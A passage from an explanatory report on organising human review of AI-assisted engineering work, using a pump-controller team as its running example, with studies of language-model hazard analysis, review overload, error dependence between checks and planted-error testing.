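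*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared physicians who received an AI's input after reasoning on their own with physicians who received it while still reasoning. Both arrangements improved accuracy substantially, but in some cases physicians who had been right at first switched to a wrong answer that the AI suggested. An engineer who analyses first can therefore still abandon a correct finding, though saving her original list of findings at least makes the change visible.

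### Language models as authors of hazard analyses

The choice depends largely on how well the tool lists hazards. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent test, uses 3,000 cases from carmakers' safety projects, all about a car that accelerates when it should not. For each situation, such as a car at 40 km/h with another vehicle ahead, certified engineers had described what could happen and rated how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. Together, these ratings determine the risk class, which sets how strict the safety requirements must be.

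Nine language models did the same work on 1,000 of the cases. Another model scored their descriptions from 0 to 1 against the engineers' versions, and its scores agreed closely with those of human experts in a sample of 180.

| Part of the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Who is at risk | 0.96 or higher for all nine models, with three solved examples in the prompt |
| How the fault leads to harm in this situation | 0.20 at best |
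| Risk class, share correct | 53% at best |
| Risk class, macro-F1 | 0.26 at best |

Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each risk class and averages the results, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A program with a few fixed rules scored 0.17, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the most dangerous kind of mistake more common, which was putting a hazard that the engineers had rated higher in the lowest class, where ordinary quality control is enough. The share of hazards underrated in this way rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

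Many of the weak descriptions left out the circumstances. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road that hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a car that accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle in front. The model's description was plausible, but it omitted the slope and the distance, which affect whether the driver can stop in time. The pump team's tool made a similar mistake when it ranked the flow sensor first without information about the thicker liquid.

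Older tests support the same conclusion, according to Siddique's summary. In a 2025 test of four language models on HAZOP, a method that examines a process for deviations such as too little flow, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios the models produced were valid. In a 2024 test of ChatGPT on another method, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions it listed.

These results describe the quality of what the models wrote. They do not measure recall, which would require a complete list of real hazards, and nobody has one. Wu and colleagues also gave the models each situation, so their test does not show whether a model would identify one that nobody had mentioned. They tested the models on one kind of fault, without engineers. The pump team can estimate the tool's recall for its own product from past changes.

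A long list of unsafe commands can still be incomplete. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool for STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands in a control system. A language model first describes who controls what. The software then creates four rows for each command in that description, one for each way a command can be unsafe, and the model must fill in each row or explain why it does not apply. The tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands for each system. The table covers every command in the description, but if the model leaves one out, the table has no rows for it.

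The pump team can reverse this division by having an engineer list the situations and the tool analyse each one. Suppose she lists three operating states (starting, running and stopping), three inlet conditions (full, partly blocked and empty), thin or thick liquid, and a working or failed flow sensor. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 situations. For each one, the tool reports whether the motor could run dry for more than ten seconds and cites the line of code and the data sheet. The task then resembles the court's, because the questions are fixed and the evidence can be checked. Only the engineer could have included thick liquid, because she learned about it by phoning the plant.

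### A rule for choosing the arrangement

The choice depends mainly on whether somebody can write down the questions before the analysis starts, and on what a miss would cost.

| The task | Arrangement | Example for the pump team |
|---|---|---|
| The questions are fixed, and each answer can cite a record | Tool first | Checking 36 listed situations against the code and the data sheet |
| The search is open, but a miss costs only time | Tool first | Suggesting causes of a fault |
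| The search is open, and a miss could wreck a pump or injure somebody | Engineer first | Looking for hazards in a change to the dry-running limit |
| As above, and the design is new to the team | Two or more engineers and the tool working apart | Analysing the first pump with a new type of seal |
| The answer depends on knowledge outside the records or on weighing consequences | Clerical tool | Rating how serious a hazard is, or choosing the limit |

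When a miss would be serious, the tool should go first only if it has also found at least as many defects as an engineer on past cases. Siddique's corrected threshold is slightly lower, 0.84 for an engineer who finds 0.85 of defects, but it rests on assumed values and the difference is too small to matter. The engineer also has to answer every question herself, including those where the tool found nothing wrong.

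The pump team's tool meets this condition for finding defects overall, but nobody has measured how well it finds hazards that depend on unusual operating conditions, where the car study found models weakest. Until the team has that figure, having the engineer analyse first is the safer choice for open searches, and it also gives the engineer practice.

For the engineer-first order to work, the software should hide the tool's findings until the engineer has saved his own list. He then reviews the tool's additional findings and records whether he accepts each one. He should have as much time to write his list as he had before the tool was introduced, because the advantage of this order disappears quickly when that time shrinks. In the example of the twelve-second limit, he might have listed seal wear and a failed temperature sensor but missed the empty inlet. The tool would then have added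 that hazard after he had done his own search.

Working apart is worth the effort less often, since every engineer has to analyse the same design. It adds more when the engineers and the tool tend to miss different hazards, so a team gains most by choosing people with different experience. A service engineer who has repaired pumps at customers' plants may know that liquids can thicken on cold mornings, while a colleague who wrote the controller's code may not.

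## Fitting the review work to the time reviewers have

Engineers have trouble keeping time free to make their own lists of hazards, because AI agents also speed up the writing of changes, and every extra change needs a review.

### Where the faster work piles up

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra work reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted AI tools with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from line completion to agents that work alone.

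| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 2.8 times |
| Changes sent for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human work, H. The standard formula for this is

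output = (a × X^r + (1 − a) × H^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a sets how much X counts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other, and at 0 neither can replace the other. Their estimate is 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. If both inputs have equal weight, doubling X while human work stays the same raises output by only 21%, and unlimited X raises it by at most 26%.

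Demirer and colleagues inferred from this pattern that humans were the bottleneck, but they did not time any reviews. Each release may also contain more changes than it used to, so the number of releases would understate what users received.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied review directly at one medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of changes they completed each month by using AI. The researchers analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21 changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so its share of the increase is uncertain. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI alone multiplied output by about 1.5.

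Reviewers had to handle the full increase, whatever its cause. The company also had more developers by then, so the total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The next table applies the published percentages to 100 changes before the increase and 310 after it.

| What human reviewers did | Before, of 100 changes | After, of 310 changes |
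|---|---|---|
| Left a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review the change | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes that received a written comment grew about 1.7 times, hardly faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer commented on about as many changes as before. Most of the additional changes were approved without comment or got no human review. Automated reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end, up from 19%.

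Changes that did get a written comment also took longer. Before the increase, one in ten took more than about 63 hours from the first edit to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank again, but mainly because fewer changes went through careful review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix, after the researchers adjusted for their greater overall activity. The researchers acknowledge that these measures are rough and miss many defects. The measures may suit the pump team even less, because if a reviewer approved a faulty cold-start limit in May, nobody would complain until the first cold morning.

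The company was unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code but by only about 12% in code begun before 2022, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. A team that maintains an old pump controller may therefore never see its output double.

### What reviewers report

The extra load extends beyond that company. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey on AI-written changes, most respondents reported more changes to review and low-effort submissions from newcomers. Newman and colleagues give the most detailed account. They interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads, then surveyed 2,590 at the same company. The median respondent reviewed for 6 to 10 hours a week.

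The table gives the share of respondents who encountered each problem at least about half the time, and the shares who encountered it more often or less often than before AI-assisted programming. Between 242 and 317 people answered each comparison question.

| Problem | At least half the time | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
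| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| I spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The same kinds of mistakes kept appearing | 23% | 24% | 32% |

The last two problems have become less common. Some interviewees suggested that more changes now have a written description because a tool produces it. But interviewees had described more repeated mistakes, while the survey found fewer. Newman and colleagues had chosen interviewees with heavy review loads, and one of the two main groups worked on a lot of old code, where interviewees found AI less accurate.

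Interviewees attributed some of the pressure to authors who wanted quick decisions. One developer remarked that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Others blamed managers who counted completed changes and assumed that a task an agent finished in 40 minutes was done. When authors couldn't explain their changes, reviewers had to work out the purpose alone. Some authors passed the reviewer's comments to their agent and returned whatever it produced. Reviewers also see designs later than they used to, since 44% agreed that authors now discuss design with them less in advance and 20% disagreed.

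Fifty-six percent of respondents said it had become harder to keep up with reviews, while 22% said it had become easier. None of four measures of AI use, such as how often people used it to review and how often they saw automated comments, was associated with less difficulty. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty.

The most likely reason is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, as several interviewees said they did. The survey can't rule out that AI adds to the load, since reviewers also have to check its comments. But most respondents (68%) thought AI had made their reviewing faster, while 11% thought it had made it slower. Both results can be true if the number of changes grows faster than the time per review falls.

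### The pump team's hours

The pump team has 160 hours a month for review, or 20 for each of its eight engineers. A thorough review takes 45 minutes, so 200 changes need 200 × 45 / 60 = 150 hours. The remaining ten hours would cover only 13 more changes.

Suppose AI agents double the number of changes to 400 a month, and the number with a serious defect doubles from 10 to 20. Thorough reviews would now take 300 hours a month. If the team kept to 45 minutes per review, it could finish 213 changes a month, and the other 187 would join the queue. After three months, 561 changes would be waiting, more than two and a half months of reviewing.

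Few managers would tolerate such a queue, so in practice the reviews get shorter. If the 160 hours are spread evenly, each change gets 24 minutes. The calculations below assume that an engineer who searches without the tool's list finds 80% of serious defects in 45 minutes, 55% in 24 minutes and 40% in 15 minutes. The 80% is the engineers' usual recall, and the other two figures are guesses based on the idea that reviewers find the easy defects first.

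At 24 minutes, the engineers find 11 of the 20 defects and miss 9. Before the increase, they missed 2 a month. The tool's list would catch some of the 9.

The direct solution is to spend more hours on review. The team is 140 hours short each month, which is 17.5 hours per engineer, or about four a week. The obvious source is the time agents save on writing code, provided managers don't fill it with more changes. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 34% of respondents were already giving review more time, and they rated it as highly as any other way of coping.

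### Sending reviewers less work

Survey respondents also marked which measures other than AI tools they had used or seen for dealing with review problems, then chose the two most helpful. The table lists nine of the fourteen measures.

| Measure | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose and the decisions they made | 36% | 26% |
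| The team writes down what people know about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors submit only changes that are ready | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| Training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

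The two leading measures move work back to the author, who knows the change best and can do that work with the least effort. Training looks better than its place in the table suggests, because nearly as many people chose it as had seen it tried. These are opinions about what helps, and nobody tested whether the measures shortened reviews or caught more defects.

For the start-up limit, the author could write that cold liquid takes six or seven seconds to flow and that the seal can run dry for ten seconds. The reviewer would then know to open the seal's data sheet first. The author could also run the automated review and deal with its comments before a colleague sees the change. But an author who never thought of an empty inlet will probably overlook it again when checking the work, so this step can't replace a second person.

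These measures take little effort, but they would not be enough for the pump team. If they cut a thorough review from 45 minutes to 35, the 400 changes would still take 233 hours to review.

### Spending the hours unevenly

A team without enough review hours can spend more time on risky changes than on others. The pump team could rank its 400 changes by risk, then review the top 120 for 45 minutes each (90 hours) and the other 280 for 15 minutes each (70 hours). This takes the same 160 hours, and every change still gets some human review, unlike the fault reports that the tool files on its own when its confidence is above the threshold.

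The result depends on how many of the 20 defects land in the top group. If x of them do, reviewers find

0.8 × x + 0.4 × (20 − x) = 8 + 0.4 × x

| How the team spends its time | Defects in the top group | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes for every change | No ranking | 11 |
| Good ranking | 15 | 14 |
| Barely useful ranking | 8 | 11.2 |
| Random ranking | 6 | 10.4 |

A random ranking puts 30% of the defects in the top group, because that group contains 30% of the changes. Reviewers then find fewer defects than they would with no ranking, because recall rises by 25 percentage points on the top 120 changes but falls by 15 on the other 280, which contain 70% of the defects.

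Ranking is worthwhile only if the top group contains at least 8 of the 20 defects. A random ranking would put 6 there on average and would reach 8 in more than one month in five, so one good month is weak evidence that the ranking works.

A better test is to rank last year's 2,400 changes using only what the team knew at the time, and count how many of the 120 serious defects fall in the top 30%. The count needs to be at least 45, which a random ranking would reach only about one time in twenty.

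The threshold of 8 depends on the guess about what share of defects short reviews find. If 15 minutes found only 20% of defects, the top group would have to contain 12 of the 20 defects. If the team skipped the low-risk changes and reviewed 213 others thoroughly, those 213 would have to contain 14. Skipping changes also raises the question of whether a person must approve every change.

Ranking changes by the tool's own warnings sends reviewers to the defects the tool has already found. With 90% recall and 60% precision, the tool flags 30 of the 400 changes, including 18 of the 20 defective ones. If the team filled the other 90 places in the top group with unflagged changes chosen at random, each of the two defects the tool missed would have a 24% chance of a thorough review. Reviewers would then find each missed defect about 50% of the time, compared with 55% if they spread their time evenly.

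The ranking should therefore rely mainly on other information, such as whether the change affects the protection against dry running, whether the part is new, and whether anyone can undo the change once it is on a customer's pump. The flagged changes need a separate check, which is often short because the reviewer knows what to look for.

An author's reputation has become a less useful guide to how closely to read a change. Interviewees told Newman and colleagues that they used to read a reliable colleague's work less closely, but could no longer tell how much of a change that colleague had written or even read. Of the survey respondents asked how they rationed their attention, 36% said they assessed the risk of a change to decide how closely to read it. The survey did not show that this worked better than other approaches, such as reviewing a smaller part of the code.

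A reviewer with 15 minutes is probably better off answering a short list of fixed questions than rushing the full search, given how well the law students in the court study did with seven set requirements. For the pump controller, the reviewer could ask whether the change can delay a motor stop, whether it affects behaviour when a sensor fails, and whether a test covers the new behaviour. If the change can delay a motor stop, it moves to the top group.

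### An algorithm that learns where to check

A team uses ranking to decide how closely to read changes before they go ahead. The team also checks samples of the work the tool has done alone, such as the fault reports it files, and has to decide how many checks each kind of work gets. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents an algorithm that makes this second decision as the checking proceeds. It assumes that an AI system answers every case cheaply, people check some of the answers, and the team wants an accurate average for each type of case.

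1. For each type, the algorithm compares the human answers it has so far with the AI's answers to the same cases.
2. It calculates how much the human answers still vary after it has made the best use of the AI's. Ye and colleagues call this the difficulty, and it is the variance of (human answer − λ × AI answer). The algorithm sets λ between 0 and 1 to make the variance as small as possible, and λ = 0 means that it ignores the AI.
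3. It adds a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for types with few checks. This stops it from neglecting a type that looked easy by luck.
4. It sends the next check to the type where one more human answer would reduce the total error most for its cost, and gives more weight to types the team considers important.
5. It updates its figures and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

If the algorithm knew the difficulties from the start, the best plan would follow a rule the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934:

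number of checks ∝ √(importance × difficulty / cost)

Suppose the pump team wants to know how often the tool misfiles reports about the display, the motor and the flow sensor, and has time for 90 checks. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of wrong answers. If all three types are equally important and take the same time to check, the rule gives the following plan.

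| Reports about | Share misfiled | √(p × (1 − p)) | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display | 4% | 0.20 | 20 |
| The motor | 10% | 0.30 | 30 |
| The flow sensor | 20% | 0.40 | 40 |

This plan reduces the total squared error of the three estimates by about 7% compared with doing 30 checks for each type. The team doesn't know the shares when it starts, so the algorithm estimates them as it allocates the checks.

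Ye and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data and on a survey of more than 2,000 people in which a language model predicted the answers to 68 questions. In the simulation, it matched the accuracy of spreading human answers evenly while using up to 22.7% fewer of them. In the survey, the reduction was at most 4.5%. The gains were larger in scenarios constructed so that importance, cost and difficulty varied widely, where errors were up to 40% lower than with an even spread. The researchers also proved that the loss from not knowing the difficulties in advance shrinks quickly as the budget grows, but only for simple averages and one version of the algorithm.

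For a small team, the saving is hardly worth the trouble. The pump team checks about 60 automatically filed reports in six months, so a 4.5% saving would spare it fewer than three checks.

The algorithm also selects reports to make estimates accurate, whereas a reviewer tries to find as many errors as possible. If the tool misfiled every report about a new sensor, the variance among those reports would be zero, and the algorithm would soon stop selecting them because further checks would not improve the estimate. A team that wants to catch errors would check all of them. The method therefore suits the monthly sample, but using it to choose which design changes to review would be a mistake.

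### Signs that reviewers are overloaded

Reviewer overload builds up gradually while the number of completed changes, which managers tend to watch, keeps rising. The pump team can track five other figures, most of which are already in its records.

| Sign | What happened at the company He and colleagues studied | What the pump team counts |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reviews | Working time not recorded | Review hours divided by changes, 45 minutes at first |
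| Larger changes | Median size rose from 35 to 61 lines | Median lines per change each month |
| Approvals without comment | Roughly doubled for the median reviewer, whose reviews with comments stayed at about three a month | Share of high-risk changes approved without a comment |
| Longer waits | Slowest tenth of carefully reviewed changes took 73 hours or more, up from 63 | Time from submission to approval, for high-risk changes only |
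| No human review | Rose from 11% to 32% of changes | Any change that no second person has opened |

Approving a corrected spelling mistake on the display without a comment may be reasonable, so the team should look at high-risk changes separately. It should do the same for waiting times, because the average across all changes falls when more of them skip careful review.

The definitions also have to stay the same from month to month. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined changes that AI agents had written in public projects. Over half of those completed in mid-2025 had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people, which suggests that oversight was recovering. However, the rate of independent review was above or below the rate for human-written changes depending on whether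 the developer who had started the agent counted as a reviewer. The pump team should not count that developer, who is in effect the author.

Besides lack of time, silent approvals can increase because objecting usually takes more effort than agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people recruited online a series of emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants only had to mark the wrong figures, while others also had to supply the right ones. Those with the extra work corrected less and accepted more wrong figures, and a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors.

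Online participants copying figures from tables differ from engineers who know their product, but the remedy takes little effort. The pump team can ask reviewers to write one line saying what they checked, whether they approve or object. An objection then takes no more writing than an approval, and the author corrects the defect. A colleague can also see from the line whether anyone opened the seal's data sheet.

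The team needs to agree in advance how to respond when the signs appear, because a reviewer under pressure will find it hard to refuse a colleague's change. The simplest response is to limit the number of changes waiting for review. Once the limit is reached, nobody submits another change, and the engineers whose agents are producing the changes review instead. With 160 hours a month for review, the team finishes about 50 thorough reviews a week, so a limit of 50 keeps the wait to about a week.

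## Measuring how many errors the tool and the reviewers catch

The pump team has only guessed how many defects its reviewers find in 24 or 15 minutes, and it has assumed that a reviewer will often catch what the tool misses. It can measure both and use the results to help decide when to give the tool more work and when to take work back.

### Defects that both checks miss

The tool misses 10% of serious defects and an engineer working alone misses 20%. If the two fail independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of them. This assumes that the defects the tool misses are no harder for the engineer to find than the others, which is often untrue. For example, a hazard that appears only with a thicker liquid is hard for both to find if the records don't mention that liquid. Dependence is the degree to which a second check tends to fail where the first has failed.

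Nuclear engineers have put numbers on dependence for decades. Swain and Guttmann (1983), in *Handbook of Human-Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, gave formulas for five levels of it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that one formula covers all five (THERP is the handbook's method for predicting human error):

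chance that the second check misses a defect the first has missed = d + (1 − d) × k

k is the second check's miss rate if it fails independently of the first, and d is how dependent the two checks are. The table uses the tool as the first check and the engineer as the second, so k is 20%. The last two columns apply the rates to the pump team's 10 serious defects a month.

| Dependence | d | Engineer misses, of the tool's misses | Both miss, of all defects | Missed defects a month | Missed defects a year |
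|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20% | 2% | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| Low | 1/20 | 24% | 2.4% | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 31% | 3.1% | 0.31 | 3.8 |
| High | 1/2 | 60% | 6% | 0.60 | 7.2 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 1.00 | 12 |

With zero dependence between the two checks, a serious defect gets past both about every five months. With high dependence, one gets past both about every seven weeks, even though each check is just as effective on its own.

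The formula works properly only if you start with the check that misses less. Starting with the engineer at high dependence gives a combined miss rate of 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 11%, which is impossible because the tool alone misses only 10%.

The five values of d are also weak evidence. Yang and Park point out that the handbook documented no basis for them and recommended revising them once data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. An analyst picks a level by judging how closely two tasks are related in time, place and function. When an engineer reads the tool's list and decides about the change straight afterwards, the two tasks are closely related in all three.

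Yang and Park tried to estimate d from the mistakes of students who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. For the eight pairs of steps they list, d ranges from 20% to 100%. But for each pair, only one or two of the 12 to 16 students failed both steps, so chance could explain much of the spread. In their preliminary analysis, dependence was higher when both steps used the same part of the display, which is consistent with the handbook's view that closeness matters.

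Newer methods look for the reason one failure leads to another. In 2021 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, published a model of how the first failure changes the situation for the next action. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, released in final form in 2025. According to Yang and Park, practitioners still rely on the 1983 formulas. The pump team can use those formulas to see how much dependence matters, but it has to find its own value of d.

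Adding reviewers does not necessarily reduce the dependence between their errors. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated teaching videos without help. One biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct. An AI reviewer noticed the mistake. If each person had independently had a 20% chance of missing it, all 12 would have missed it about once in 240 million cases. They probably all missed it because they lacked the same piece of knowledge, as one of them said in a comment.

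Engineers can also miss the same error because they rely on the same calculation. In August 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord while its builders were lowering it in the water as a test. A wall inside the base cracked, and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The investigation traced the weakness largely to the designers' computer model, which divided the structure into small pieces to calculate the forces in it. In the critical part of the wall, the pieces were too large and badly shaped, so the model greatly underestimated the shear stress, which pushes one part of the concrete to slide past another. The designers then gave the wall too little reinforcement.

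Anyone who checked the reinforcement against the model's stresses would have found that the two agreed. After the accident, engineers repeated the calculation with a more suitable model, which predicted that the wall would fail near the depth where it did. Engineers could have found the error before the accident, but only with a check that did not start from the first model's results.

For the pump team, a check is more independent if it uses a different source or method. A reviewer has to open the seal's data sheet to find errors in the tool's summary of it. Testing a real pump can reveal errors in the simulator. Having the engineer save a list of hazards before seeing the tool's findings should also make the engineer's review more independent, though by an unknown amount.

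### Planting errors in normal work

A team cannot measure dependence by counting the defects it finds, since the ones that matter are those nobody finds. Comparing two lists doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the tool finds 9 defects, an engineer working without its list finds 8, and 7 are on both lists. A common estimate of the total is 9 × 8 / 7 ≈ 10.3, but it assumes that the tool and the engineer find defects independently. With complete dependence, all 8 of the engineer's defects would be among the tool's 9, and the estimate would be 9 × 8 / 8 = 9. If there were a tenth defect, the team would wrongly conclude that it had found everything and ship that defect to a customer.

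Planted errors avoid this because the team knows where they are. The team uses them to check its reviewers and its tool, much as mutation testing uses them to check tests. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Choose realistic defects.** The best source is the team's own history, above all defects that reached customers or that somebody found late. A second engineer confirms that each one is a real defect and that a reviewer could find it with the usual documents. Dong and colleagues, who also planted errors, had to discard 8 of their 34 because the experts disagreed about the right answer or needed outside knowledge to find it.
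2. **Hide them in normal work.** The planted change has an ordinary description and size, and arrives at an ordinary time. An engineer who has agreed to take part submits it.
3. **Remove them before release.** One person who does not review keeps a list of all planted errors. The code stays in a copy that the release software cannot use, and before every release someone compares the release with the list. As soon as the reviewer has decided, he learns that the change was planted.
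4. **Tell staff that the practice exists.** They don't know when an error is coming, but they know that some will. The team uses the results to judge its arrangement, and managers do not use them to rate individuals, because people would soon warn each other about planted changes.
5. **Record who caught what.** For each error, the team notes whether the tool flagged it, whether the reviewer found it and how long the review took.

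Reviewers who know that errors are being planted will probably look harder. This is useful, but measured recall may then be higher than recall was before the planting began. Planting only a few errors keeps this effect small. Five a month among the pump team's 200 changes add 5 × 45 minutes of reviewing, or less than four hours, and the team has ten hours to spare.

The team also needs to know how far it can trust a small count. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, their measured recall is 75%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives the range of true recall that fits this result. With n errors and a measured share p, it is

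(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 15 of 20, it gives 53% to 89%. The same 75% becomes more informative as the count grows.

| Errors caught | Time needed at 5 a month | Range for the true recall |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 4 months | 53% to 89% |
| 45 of 60 | 1 year | 63% to 84% |
| 180 of 240 | 4 years | 69% to 80% |

After four months, the pump team could not tell whether its reviewers were still finding 80% of defects, as they do in a thorough review, or only the 55% it had assumed for 24-minute reviews. The result did rule out a rate as low as 40%. A planted-error programme therefore reveals a large drop early but takes years to reveal a small one.

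The measured share also helps to estimate the number of real defects. If reviewers catch 75% of the planted errors and find 9 real defects in the same period, there were probably about 9 / 0.75 = 12 in total, though the range is wide, from 10 to 17. Both figures depend on planted errors being as hard to find as real ones.

To measure dependence, the team can select the errors instead of waiting for the tool to miss some. It runs the tool on a large number of candidate errors, keeps those the tool misses, and gives them to reviewers. If reviewers miss about 20% of ordinary planted errors and 60% of these, dependence is high. Yang and Park's formula turns such counts into an estimate of d:

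d = (m − w × k) / (w × (1 − k))

Here w is the number of errors the first check missed, and m is the number that both missed. Suppose the reviewers miss 5 of 12 errors that the tool missed. Then d = (5 − 12 × 0.2) / (12 × 0.8) = 0.27, which is between moderate and high dependence. But with only 12 errors, the reviewers' true miss rate on such errors could be anywhere from 15% to 72%, so d could be anywhere from zero to about 0.65. The team needs several dozen such errors before it can choose a dependence level from the table.

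### Experts who doubted the AI but rarely changed their ratings

Researchers can also plant errors in the tool's output to measure whether reviewers notice when the tool is wrong. Dong and colleagues did this in the second part of their experiment. The 12 experts had already rated each video from 1 to 5 on ten criteria without the AI. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points. They discarded eight of these, so the results cover 26. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were deliberate.

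| | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted errors the experts disagreed with | 44% |
| Planted scores that were too high | 51% |
| Planted scores that were too low | 40% |
| Planted errors two points from the AI's original score | 29% |
| Planted errors four points from the AI's original score | 55% |
| Correct scores the experts disagreed with | 10% |

The experts changed their own rating in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, and 17% of those changes moved towards the planted score. Because they had rated the videos first, an unchanged rating meant that the planted error had not influenced them, even if they had failed to object to it. This supports recording a judgement before seeing the tool's judgement, although no group saw the AI's scores first.

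The experts were nearly as reluctant to change their ratings when the AI was right, revising 17% of them although the AI's advice would often have improved them. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error still fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Part of this gain may come from rating the same video twice, which the study can't rule out because no group did so without the AI.

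At the same rates, a reviewer on the pump team would reject 2.6 of the tool's 6 false alarms a month and 0.9 of its 9 correct flags. He would therefore dismiss almost as many real defects as the tool misses. Engineers should do better than this, because checking a flag against a data sheet is less subjective than rating a teaching video, and the experts who rated the videos agreed with each other only moderately even without the AI. But engineers could still reject correct flags, so the team should plant both correct and false flags, then count how many correct ones the reviewers reject and how many false ones they accept.

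### Counting related cases only once

A planted-error test can seem to show an improvement that isn't there. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted a defect in each of eight files and tested several arrangements of AI reviewers. In one, two AI models made a single pass. In others, each model then revised its findings in a second pass, either with or without seeing the other's list. The reviewers examined every file three times in each arrangement, giving 24 results per arrangement. Kwon also ran a competing tool.

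| Comparison | Defects found | p, counting 24 separate results | p, grouping results by file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second pass without the other model's list, against one pass | 22 against 14 of 24 | 0.017 | 0.0625 |
| Second pass with the other model's list, against the competing tool | 18 against 9 of 24 | 0.019 | 0.109 |

Both differences look significant at the 0.05 threshold if each result is counted separately, but neither is significant if the three results for the same file are counted as one case. The repeated runs added little new information because the reviewers found the defect either every time or never in 21 of the 32 combinations of file and arrangement.

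In the first comparison, the second pass did better on five files, worse on none, and equally well on three. If the arrangements were equally good, each of the five files that differed would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the probability that all five agree would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Five files therefore cannot give a probability below 0.05 even when they all agree, but six would give 0.031. Kwon estimates that a proper test would need 12 to 25 files, and that running the same eight more times would not help.

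Chance also had a larger effect than the differences Kwon was looking for. Two arrangements gave the models identical instructions for the first pass, but one found 15 of the 24 defects in that pass and the other found 20. Kwon did not confirm that the model versions and settings were the same, so the gap may not be entirely due to chance. The competing tool returned nothing in 7 of its 24 runs and found the defect in 9 of the other 17. A team has to decide in advance whether to count an empty answer as a miss. The pump team should, since a defect goes unreported either way.

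Kwon designed both the test files and the AI review process being evaluated, so the results are weak evidence about other tools. The method still applies to planted errors in human review. If four engineers review the same planted change, the team has tested one defect, not four. If 20 planted errors all concern a missing sensor reading, they show only how well reviewers find that kind of error. The team should spread the planted errors over different parts of the controller and different reviewers, and count by change when comparing two arrangements.

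### Who noticed the errors in a set of X-ray experiments

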